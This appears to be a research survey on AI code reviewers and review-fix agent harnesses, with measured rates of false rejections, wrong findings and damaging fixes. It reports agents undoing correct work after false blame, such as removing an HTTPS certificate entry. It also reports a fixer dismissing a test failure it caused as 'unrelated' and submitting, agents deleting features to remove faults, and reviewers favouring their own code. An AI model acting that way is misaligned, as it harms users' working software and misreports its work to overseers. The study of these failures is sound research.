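For this reviewer, *r* is 97.56%, so a rejection multiplies the odds that the work is faulty by about 3.7. When half the work is faulty, a rejection raises those odds from 1:1 to about 3.7:1. When a tenth is faulty, the odds rise from 1:9 to only about 0.4:1, so rejected work is still more likely to be correct than faulty.

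For 90% of rejections to be correct, the reviewer's false rejection rate would have to be at most 1.2% when 10% of the work is faulty, and at most 0.11% when 1% is. The lowest rate Mahmud measured was 1.8%. These limits assume that recall stays the same. Better workers may leave subtler faults that are harder to find, which would make the share of correct rejections even lower.

The trade-off between prompts also depends on how much of the work is faulty. If half of the 1,000 pieces are faulty, Claude catches nine more faults with the longest prompt than with the shortest but rejects 49 more correct pieces, or about five for each extra fault caught. If a tenth are faulty, it catches about two more faults and rejects 88 more correct pieces, or about 48 for each.

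False alarms take time to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning from a static analyser, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. If a reviewer's objections take as long to check, the 236 false rejections in the middle row would take between 39 and 79 hours.

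### Wrong verdicts, wrong findings and bad changes

A reviewer that wrongly rejects a correct program doesn't always propose a harmful fix. Farrag ran 406 fixes that reviewers had proposed for supposedly correct programs, and 335 passed the tests. As far as the tests could show, those fixes were at worst unnecessary. The other 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or didn't run. After Farrag excluded programs that turned out to have real defects, 35 of the remaining 121 fixes (28.9%) failed the tests or didn't run. Reviews of correct programs produced a harmful fix about 1.7% of the time.

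A wrong finding is a false claim about the work. In a case from Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would never stop loading more questions. The developer replied that the server signals to the page when there are no more to load. The finding was wrong, but adding an extra check to the page might have done no harm. A reviewer can also find a real fault but propose a change that makes the program worse.

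Lin and colleagues report that 24.4% of the CodeRabbit comments with replies described problems that didn't exist. People classified only 297 of the comments. GPT-5.1 classified the rest, and its labels matched the human labels substantially but not perfectly. The developers' replies served as the standard, so a comment counted as false if a developer wrongly dismissed a real bug.

Cynthia and colleagues classified discussions by hand and found incorrect suggestions in 14.3% of them. They chose these from unresolved comments that the change's author had replied to, so the figure doesn't apply to all comments. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's, but they can mark a comment as resolved without making the suggested change.

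Counting by review instead of by comment can make a reviewer look more accurate. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute over Sashiko, an AI reviewer for changes to the Linux kernel. Andrew Morton, who wants to make it mandatory for the kernel's memory management code, pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, and that the rate per comment was worse. For example, if 100 reviews have three comments each, and 60 of the reviews identify exactly one real bug while the other 40 identify none, only 20% of the comments are right.

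The table shows what each of these rates measures.

| Rate | What it counts | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen: 26.2% | Correct programs that Claude rejected | Wrong verdict |
| Mahmud: 6% | Right rejections whose explanation missed the real defect | Wrong or vague finding |
| Lin and colleagues: 24.4% | CodeRabbit comments, among those with replies, about problems that didn't exist | Wrong finding |
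| Cynthia and colleagues: 14.3% | Unresolved discussions of an incorrect suggestion | Wrong finding or bad change |
| Sashiko: about 40% | Reviews that found no real bug | Wrong findings, counted by review |
| Farrag: 17.5% | Fixes for supposedly correct programs that failed or didn't run | Bad change |

Only Farrag's rate comes from running the proposed changes, which were to short benchmark programs. The studies of deployed reviewers relied on developers' replies, so they don't show how many of the proposed changes would have made the software worse.

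### Reasons before verdicts, and better evidence

The simplest remedy is to ask the reviewer for its reason before its verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first. Three models that gave short answers became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they had to trace the design step by step and write the reason first, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%.

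Putting the reason before the verdict alone raised accuracy by 8 points, while the instruction to trace the design alone lowered it by 1 point. In one case with the standard format, Gemma 4 answered "correct" and then explained why the design was faulty. It gave the right verdict when the reason came first. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, and each model gave the same verdict all five times for 93% to 94% of the designs. The models mostly repeated their errors, so voting couldn't remove them.

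Test results can help reviewers if the tests are good enough. Farrag showed reviewers what each program returned for the examples in its requirement. This lowered the false rejection rate by 1.5 points, but by only 0.4 points under the final labels, which could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues gave reviewers the results of the official tests, which had also determined whether each patch counted as correct. Five of six reviewers then caught more faults and rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged all 122 patches correctly.

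A team that reviews new work doesn't have such an answer key, so Guo and colleagues also tried a system that looks for errors in the code and generates its own tests. It keeps a test only if the test fails on the unpatched project, which shows that the test checks something the patch should change. On 121 patches, this system caught 76% of the faulty ones but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. A rejection therefore raised the odds that a patch was faulty by only about 15%. Most false rejections came from cases that the automatic checks couldn't decide and left to the reviewer.

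### Running the proposed fix

When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen's filter tests the objection by running both versions on the benchmark's tests and on more inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement.

| Original | Fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix broke it |
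| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the reviewer again, up to twice, and keeps the rejection if the case stays unresolved |

The filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model, because some faulty programs passed the limited tests.

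In these results, the filter used the benchmark's hidden tests, which a reviewer of new code wouldn't have. Farrag therefore also tried it with only the examples in each requirement. With either the examples or the hidden tests, false rejection of Python programs fell from 12.5% to 8.6% and false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

The filter reversed only 62 of the 195 rejections counted as false in this test, but many of the others may have been correct. In 82 of them, the original program and the fix gave different outputs for some input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the fix's output in 57 of those and the original's in only two. When Farrag left out programs with known defects, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections.

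### Checking whether a finding responds to a repair

The filter needs code that runs and tests or examples to run it on. Song, Haque and colleagues (2027), in *CIVER*, describe a method that trains a model to score individual findings instead. Suppose a reviewer reports that a function doesn't check for a missing value. CIVER compares the original code with three kinds of altered version:

- a targeted repair, which adds the check;
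- an unrelated change, for example to another function;
- a change that keeps the behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable.

If the finding is real, its score should fall after the targeted repair and stay the same after the other changes. If the function already had the check, the repair removes no fault, so the score should barely move. For a finding *c*, with *p* as the estimated probability that it is valid, the method looks at

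$$\Delta = p(\text{original code}, c) - p(\text{repaired code}, c)$$

This difference should be clearly positive for a real fault and close to zero for a false one. Training also penalises CIVER if unrelated or harmless changes affect the score.

Song and colleagues tested CIVER on AACR-Bench, a set of code changes with defects that experts have verified. GPT-5.6 wrote the original reviews.

| Method | False findings per pull request | Precision | Recall |
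|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 2.14 | 72% | 58% |
| Findings checked by another model call | 1.92 | 73% | 55% |
| Prompt inspired by the fix-guided filter | 1.92 | 73% | 54% |
| CIVER | 1.65 | 77% | 57% |

CIVER removed about 23% of the false findings with almost no loss of recall. The gain in precision is less certain. Song and colleagues report 77% precision for CIVER, but they also report six findings per pull request, and if 1.65 of those are false, precision is 72.5%. The same calculation gives the stated precision for the other three methods. CIVER also drops duplicate findings, so its figures may not all count the same set of findings.

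On AACR-Bench, CIVER was better at recognising repairs than false findings. It ranked 76% of pairs of faulty and repaired code correctly, but its AUROC for separating valid findings from false ones was only 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the reviewer alone and 0.5 for guessing. It ranked up to 89% of pairs correctly on SWE-Review-Bench but only 43% on SWE-PRBench. On one set of unfamiliar projects, where the task was to predict which comments asked for a code change, false positives rose from 0.34 to 0.42 per pull request, while recall rose from 60% to 84%.

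Filtering works much better when each warning is specific. Du and colleagues used language models to check 433 warnings from Tencent's static analyser, 328 of them false. A method that combined a model with analysis of the possible paths through the code removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real ones. Each warning named one of three faults, such as division by zero, so the model could check whether that fault could ever occur. A filter has far less to check when a reviewer says only that the logic is wrong, the most common objection in Jin and Chen's study.

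## What happens when an agent acts on a bad review?

A false rejection wastes time, but correct work stays correct until a fixer changes it. Suppose an agent has added discounts to an online shop, and orders of $50 or more correctly get 10% off. A review can still lead to damage in three ways:

- The finding is wrong and the fixer obeys it. The reviewer claims that the discount should start above $50, so the fixer takes it away from orders of exactly $50.
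- The finding is right but the fixer overreaches. The reviewer asks for a missing test. The fixer adds it but also rewrites the rounding of prices, which was correct.
- The reviewer's advice keeps pointing the wrong way. The agent is trying to speed up the checkout, and after every attempt the reviewer suggests another change to the database, although the payment service causes the delay. The agent runs out of attempts before it looks there.

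### Agents that accept false blame

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents damage correct work when someone wrongly blames it for a problem. The benchmark has 365 tasks in six areas: coding, files, web services, social media, running software in production, and financial transactions. The agent first does the work itself in 193 of the tasks, and in the other 172 it takes over finished work with records of why the work is right.

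In one task, billing code splits amounts in whole cents so that the parts always add up to the total. The agent is then told in a message that this code caused a mismatch in the finance department's ledger, which the agent can't see. The project's records support the code, but the agent has no access to evidence that would settle the question. The right response is to leave the code alone and ask for the missing evidence. The researchers test the final code on 17 splits and count the work as damaged if the parts of any split no longer add up to the total.

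The table shows seven of the 14 models tested in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The last column counts runs in which the agent cited the relevant evidence before it did the damage. Another model judged which runs met that description, and it agreed with human experts on 88% of a sample.

| Model | Runs with damage | Runs with damage after citing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 7.4% |
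| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 60.0% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 6.8% |

Weak models mostly accepted the claim about what was at fault and acted on it. Stronger models did less damage, but more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's damaging runs came after it had found and cited the evidence. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate's entry would turn off HTTPS, visitors' encrypted connection to the site, but it removed the entry anyway. Three other models kept the entry and asked the certificate provider to check.

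The source and wording of the accusation also affected how often agents damaged the work. Across all the models, they did so in 54% of runs when the accusation appeared in the project's instruction files, and in 12% when the doubt came only from the agent's earlier notes. The rate was 46% when the accusation invoked an authority and 17% when the wording was neutral. A harness that presents its reviewer as an authority, or saves findings in the project's instructions, may therefore make agents more likely to act on wrong findings.

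Agents also damaged work they had just checked. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged 17.5% of the work it had just finished but only 6.4% of the work it took over. The four weakest models did less damage to work they had just finished than to work they took over. Still, Sonnet 5's result is a reason for caution in harnesses where the worker fixes its own output.

Mao and colleagues then tried three protections on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, each in four different harnesses. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to show new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The second was a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third applied the same gate only when the recent transcript showed signs that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

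| Protection | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on all destructive actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate after warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

These figures show only the benefit of the protections, because every accusation in the benchmark was false. An agent that refused all corrections would get a perfect score. The experiment did not measure how many real faults would go unfixed because the agent demanded evidence that the accuser couldn't provide.

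The damage rates also don't measure how often agents obey wrong code reviews. The accusations came from teammates, files and the agent's own notes, not reviewer agents, and the researchers made sure the agent couldn't check them. But a fixer can test many findings about code. Coding tasks had the lowest damage rate of the six areas, at 28%, compared with 52% for social media.

A test can fail even when the code is correct. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem where the first solution passed all the public and hidden tests but failed one that a correction system had generated from an unreliable reference program.

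Coding agents can also follow outdated written guidance. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an old instruction file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Codex stopped rewriting the code after the researchers added one sentence meant to make agents follow the existing code. Claude Code didn't rewrite existing code with or without the sentence.

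Asking an agent to look for problems is sometimes enough to make it change correct code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave agents five correct pull requests and asked them to review the changes and fix any problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. When Haiku and Sonnet received comments from GitHub Copilot's reviewer instead, each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. None of the edits was necessary, but Wynter didn't test whether they broke anything.

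### Right findings and harmful fixes

*How AI code review can make correct code worse*, published in April 2026 by the AI company Imbue, describes what happens when agents write, review and fix code. The experiments used two reviewers, Imbue's own Vet and Anthropic's Claude Code Review. The fixer was either Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet, and each agent started with a fresh context. The tasks were bug fixes and new features for two Python projects: the web browser qutebrowser and Ansible, which automates computer management.

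The mean score didn't change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. Some reviews helped. In one task, the worker's code for Ansible passed 22 of 23 tests. Claude Code Review found two problems, and each fixer that Imbue tried corrected them and produced code that passed all 23. Other fixes improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure, such as removing an unnecessarily repeated step.

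Imbue checked for damage by having Vet review 15 patches that already passed every test. Vet reported issues in eight of them. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two were real problems or possible edge cases. After the fixers acted on the findings, one of the 15 patches failed tests it had passed before. With so few patches, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

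A harmless review request can lead an agent to break working code, as happened in qutebrowser. Opus had correctly fixed how the program reads colours, and Vet asked for tests of the change. Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote how the program rounds colour values. An existing test then failed. Sonnet noticed the failure, described it as "unrelated to our changes", and submitted the code.

The worst case involved SELinux, a Linux security system. Opus had reorganised Ansible's connection to it, and the result passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review found a memory leak, a typing error and unused code. Imbue gave Sonnet either a summary of these findings or the full review with its long explanations.

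| | Summary | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines changed | 4 | 113, in 8 files |
| Tests passed before the fix | 16 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| Tests passed after the fix | 16 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Sonnet fixed all three problems when it was given the summary, but when it was given the full review, it restructured the whole connection and all nine tests of the new work failed. All eight tests of existing behaviour passed, including one that had failed before, so someone who ran only those eight would have seen an improvement.

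According to Imbue, the detailed analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach. One case can't establish this, but the same pattern appears in the number of changed lines across 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Fixer | Review it received | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |
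| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |

The full review more than doubled Sonnet's average but hardly changed Opus's. This complicates the case for asking reviewers to explain their findings. An explanation can help a person judge whether a finding is right, but a weak model making the fixes may treat it as a reason to change more.

Imbue addressed this by changing the fixer's instructions. It had originally told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. It then tried softer versions, telling the fixer to act only when confident or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its catastrophic regressions, and the exact wording made little difference. However, the fixer may now leave real faults in place.

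Models also overreach when they fix bugs without a review. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to repair bugs for which the smallest possible fix was known. Many repaired the program but changed far more than necessary. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, made more than four times as much excess change as Claude Opus 4.7.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) divided agents' patches for whole projects into small units of code. On average, 11% of the units were unnecessary, and 89% of those changed what the program did. Agents wrote 83% of the unnecessary code while making the fix and very little while exploring or debugging, so most of the extra changes are not leftovers that a harness could clean up.

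### Deleting the feature to remove the fault

An agent overreaches most when it deletes the work that contains the fault. Besides the correct pull requests, Wynter prepared 25 with planted defects, many of which broke a project's own rules. For example, one project didn't allow data-handling code to depend on web page code. An agent can satisfy this rule by moving the dependency to the right place or by deleting the file that the pull request added.

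Agents worked either alone or with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's company. The checker reports where a rule was broken and what the repair should achieve. It can also report that the agent has deleted one of the pull request's files. The table shows in how many of 125 runs the agent removed the new feature along with the fault.

| Model | Agent alone | With findings | With findings and deletion check |
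|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Accurate findings were not enough to stop Haiku and Sonnet from deleting features. A reviewer that checks only whether the reported fault is gone would accept all these deletions. The deletion check looks only for removed or emptied files, so it misses repairs that keep the file but remove the behaviour the pull request was meant to add. There were 21 such repairs to Python projects across all the set-ups.

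A fixer can also follow a correct finding too narrowly. In one pull request, a change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one of them. Haiku repaired just that call in four of five runs. When it worked alone, it repaired all four calls every time.

### Advice that misleads a search

An agent that works in rounds can get bad advice in each one, and the resulting changes may be harder to undo than a single bad fix. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gives coding models one incorrect instruction after another, then lets them try to repair the program. Some programs end up so far from their original purpose that the models can't recover them.

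*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a less obvious harm. An agent searches for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. It can try only eight of 96 set-ups, each of which combines a type of model, a way of preparing the data and a group of settings. After each trial, a language model reads the scores so far, comments on them and names the next set-up to try. The agent keeps the set-up that scored best on validation data, which the search uses to compare set-ups. The researchers then score that set-up on separate test data.

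The control is a search that picks eight set-ups at random. Scores are in AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how well a predictive model separates positive cases from negative ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03. On Adult, a census dataset, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.93 for random search. The critic had found a strong set-up in the first round and praised it in every later round, but kept proposing worse alternatives.

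The table shows the difference from random search for four of the seven critics Du and colleagues tested. Negative numbers mean the critic did harm.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.000 |
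| Bank marketing | −0.007 | +0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-g | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

Stronger models mostly avoided the large losses, but larger models did not always do better. The 70B model did worse than random on five of the six datasets, and the 14B model did so on three. Haiku 4.5 was the most capable critic in the experiment, so the results are little evidence of how today's best models would perform. The researchers chose these six datasets partly because the 8B critic had done badly on them.

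One model call did both the criticism and the selection, so the experiment can't show whether a separate worker would have followed the same advice.

The 8B critic's loss on Adult disappeared when the search could choose from 250 set-ups and try 20. Du and colleagues changed both numbers at once, so either could be the reason. The harm also depended on the task. In searches for ways to classify text, forecast figures or retrieve documents, the same critic did about as well as random search or slightly better. They suspect that the critic does harm when its general assumptions about what works don't fit the task, but they didn't test this.

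### Why consistent errors cost more than random ones

The search keeps its best result so far, so a bad choice uses up a trial but can't make that result worse. A critic that errs at random chooses about as well as random search, but one that keeps steering towards poor set-ups does worse, because random search would have spent some of those trials on good ones.

Du and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a search that otherwise chose well. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by less than 0.005 on every dataset. On most datasets, deliberately bad choices lowered it by more than 0.01 only when they made up 60% to 90% of the choices. The search needed only one to three good trials out of eight to come close to its best result, so wasting most of the others had little effect.

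A simple model shows when a critic is worth having. Suppose that one of three things happens in each trial:

- With probability *q*, the critic makes a good choice, equal to the best of *m* random picks.
- With probability *β*, it makes a misdirected choice, which can't beat the best result so far.
- Otherwise, it picks at random.

A good choice is worth *m* random picks, a misdirected choice is worth none, and a random choice is worth one. The average value of a trial, counted in random picks, is therefore

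$$qm + (1-q-\beta) = 1 + q(m-1) - \beta$$

A trial without a critic is worth exactly one random pick. The critic can help only if its trials are worth more than that, which means that

$$q(m-1) > \beta$$

Suppose the critic makes a good choice 30% of the time, and a good choice equals the best of three random picks. Then *q*(*m* − 1) is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the critic misdirects the search 20% of the time, each trial is worth 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 random picks, and eight trials are worth 11.2. If it misdirects the search 70% of the time, each trial is worth 1 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 random picks, and eight trials are worth 7.2, so random search would do better with its eight picks.

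Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. If a random pick has a chance *ε* of beating the best result so far, the best of *m* picks has a chance of 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most *mε* and can be much less. The same critic with a misdirection rate of 30% meets the condition because 0.6 is more than 0.3.

| Chance that a random pick improves the result | Chance that the critic's choice does |
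|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 46.25% |

When improvements are rare, three picks succeed nearly three times as often as one, and the critic helps. When half of all set-ups are improvements, the best of three succeeds 87.5% of the time. That is less than twice as often as a single pick, which isn't enough to make up for the misdirected trials. If *q*(*m* − 1) is no greater than *β*, the critic can't help in either case.

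Nobody has measured *q*, *m* and *β* for a real critic, so a team can't use the condition to decide whether to trust one. But the condition does explain why a low error rate isn't enough reason to trust a critic. A critic with a strong mistaken preference can do more harm than having no critic, even though one that is often wrong in no particular direction may do none.

Du and colleagues also tried a validation gate, which uses scores the search already has to decide whether to follow the critic. If the last choice failed to improve on the best result so far, the gate ignores the critic for the next trial and picks at random. Over six datasets, the critic without the gate averaged 0.0054 below random search, a much smaller loss than in the main experiment. With the gate, it averaged 0.0005 above random search, so the average loss was gone but the critic added almost no benefit.

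An agent can also protect itself against bad reviews by trying several set-ups at once and keeping the best. With a deliberately bad critic, this kind of search did clearly worse than random on one of 12 datasets, compared with nine of 12 when the search tried one set-up at a time.

### How review can help on average and still do damage

Separate reviewers raised accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Those gains are compatible with the damage described here, because an average gain is what remains after subtracting the tasks that a review broke. Let *p* be the share of work that is faulty, *g* the chance that review and fixing repair a faulty piece, and *h* the chance that they break a correct one. Then

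$$\text{net gain} = p\,g - (1-p)\,h$$

Two of the results below come from Xiang and colleagues' programming contests. The third comes from *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), in which a model had to check and rewrite its own answers to the 164 HumanEval exercises.

| Writer and reviewer | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
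| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |
| Model rewriting its own work | 4 of 8 | 51 of 156 | −47 |

In the last row, the model repaired half of the faulty programs, but there were almost 20 correct programs for every faulty one. At these rates, the second call would help only if at least about 40% of the programs started out faulty. The prompt for that call required a complete function every time, so the model rewrote programs that already worked. In a revised version, the model could answer "CORRECT", and the harness then kept the original program.

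The threshold is much lower for short programs with a better reviewer. Farrag calculates that if 10 of 100 submitted programs were faulty, reviews with an explanation and a fix would yield 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. In the same study, the reviewer proposed harmful fixes for about 1.7% of correct programs, so a fixer that applied every proposal would break about 1.5 of the other 90. If only one submission in 100 were faulty, the fixer would repair 0.9 programs and break 1.7. Repairs and breakages would be equal if 1.8% of submissions were faulty.

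The experiments on gains gave reviewers much more to improve than the experiments on damage did. Without a review, the workers in the study by Zhang and colleagues failed 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 29% of the SWE-bench tasks. All of the work in the false-accusation benchmark was correct, as were Imbue's 15 patches, so the tests could detect only damage. In the search experiments, even perfect choices would have gained less than 0.01 AUC over random search, while bad advice could lose 25 times as much.

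The quality of the findings also affects whether an agent repairs the code. In Wynter's experiment, Haiku working alone repaired the faulty pull request in 26% of runs, Sonnet in 46% and Fable in 45%. With the checker's findings and its deletion check, those rates rose to 69%, 90% and 93%. A repair counted only if it compiled and kept the new feature. Copilot's comments made no significant difference for Haiku or Sonnet. However, Wynter hadn't put the projects' rules in Copilot's custom instructions, so the experiment compares specific findings with general advice and isn't a fair comparison of the two products.

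A harness can also limit the damage by running the program after every change. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes agents that write programs for designing physical structures. In one case, the reviewer's advice led to a new error. The program failed when the harness reran it, and the agents fixed the error in the next round. Rerunning a program catches errors that stop it, but not a deleted feature or a wrong price.

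Average accuracy also counts every broken program as one lost task, whether the fault would misplace a label or make a website unavailable to every visitor. If breaking a correct program does ten times as much harm as repairing a faulty one prevents, the break-even point at Farrag's rates rises from 1.8% faulty submissions to about 16%.

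## Why do reviewers pass faulty work?

Reviewers let some kinds of faults through far more often than others. Farrag's reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty short programs. On the harder cases in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), most reviewers accepted more than three quarters of the faulty code.

Coding agents first worked through requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, and the researchers used hidden tests to judge which results were right. For each of ten models, they picked 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. They could write and run tests, but weren't told who had written each implementation. The table shows six of the ten reviewers.

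| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more faults than the others only because it rejected more work overall, and its verdicts were barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it judged both items in a pair correctly only 18.8% of the time.

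The rates are much higher than Farrag's partly because an agent had submitted every one of these wrong implementations as finished, usually after its own tests had passed. The rates therefore describe only faults that survive a capable worker's checks. Models also wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed them yet, so an implementation labeled wrong may follow a reasonable reading of its specification. This is less likely because the model that produced it had satisfied the same specification in another attempt.

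Faults that pass review also make later work harder. In the same projects, agents failed about twice as often on a request when the code it built on was already broken.

### Leniency towards plausible work

In a March 2026 engineering post, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described how much work it took to make a reviewer strict. The harness in the post builds whole applications with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator (the worker) builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator (the reviewer) opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it. Before each feature, the generator and evaluator agree on what will count as done, which for one level editor meant 27 criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the generator gets detailed feedback on what went wrong.

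Rajasekaran separated the generator from the evaluator because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The separate evaluator was lenient too. In early runs, it found real problems, then decided they didn't matter much and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable. Tuning the evaluator this way was still far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

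Rajasekaran compared the first version of the harness with a single agent on one application, a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game for more than 20 times the cost, though the evaluator had still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The harness also had a planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, and Rajasekaran doesn't report how many faults the evaluator missed before and after tuning. A worker trained or prompted against a reviewer may also learn to satisfy it without doing the work properly.

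Reviewers are also lenient outside software. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model misjudged an answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so nearly all the errors were wrong answers that the models accepted.

But reviewers can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check other agents' work. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Whether a reviewer is too lenient therefore depends on the model and on what the harness asks it to produce.

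What a reviewer has just read can also make it more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) showed three models an earlier episode of checking and repair before they judged step-by-step reasoning. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points, and the share of faults found fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. This was a net improvement for these models because they had been raising many false alarms. A reviewer that already accepts most faulty work has less to gain, which matters for harnesses that show a reviewer its earlier rounds.

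### Preference for work like the model's own

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models' output. Higher scores for its own output don't prove self-preference, because that output may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with an independent measure of quality. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment has such a measure, because hidden tests had already shown which code was wrong.

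| Reviewer | Its own wrong code accepted | Other models' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four reviewers showed no clear difference. The three GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14% to 34%) than of other models' correct code (45% to 61%). They may have recognised their own style, or they may have interpreted each request the same way as the worker did. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

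Judges seem to favour their own outputs partly because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, self-preference was stronger for the outputs that judges recognised. Familiar wording didn't fully explain the bias. Even among the outputs that a judge found least surprising, self-preference measured 1.48, where 1 means none.

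In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. The tests used only open models from 2025 or earlier, on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. If the pattern holds for code, a team that upgrades its worker and reviewer to stronger models from the same family may get better work but miss a larger share of the remaining faults.

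### Faults outside the change

Reviewers usually open the right file. For Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the difficulty came afterwards. They traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the changes that had introduced them, then had agents review those changes. Across six leading models, the reviews went as follows:

| Stage | Share of reviews |
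|---|---|
| Opened the file with the bug | 95.6% |
| Reported something about that file | 80.2% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% |

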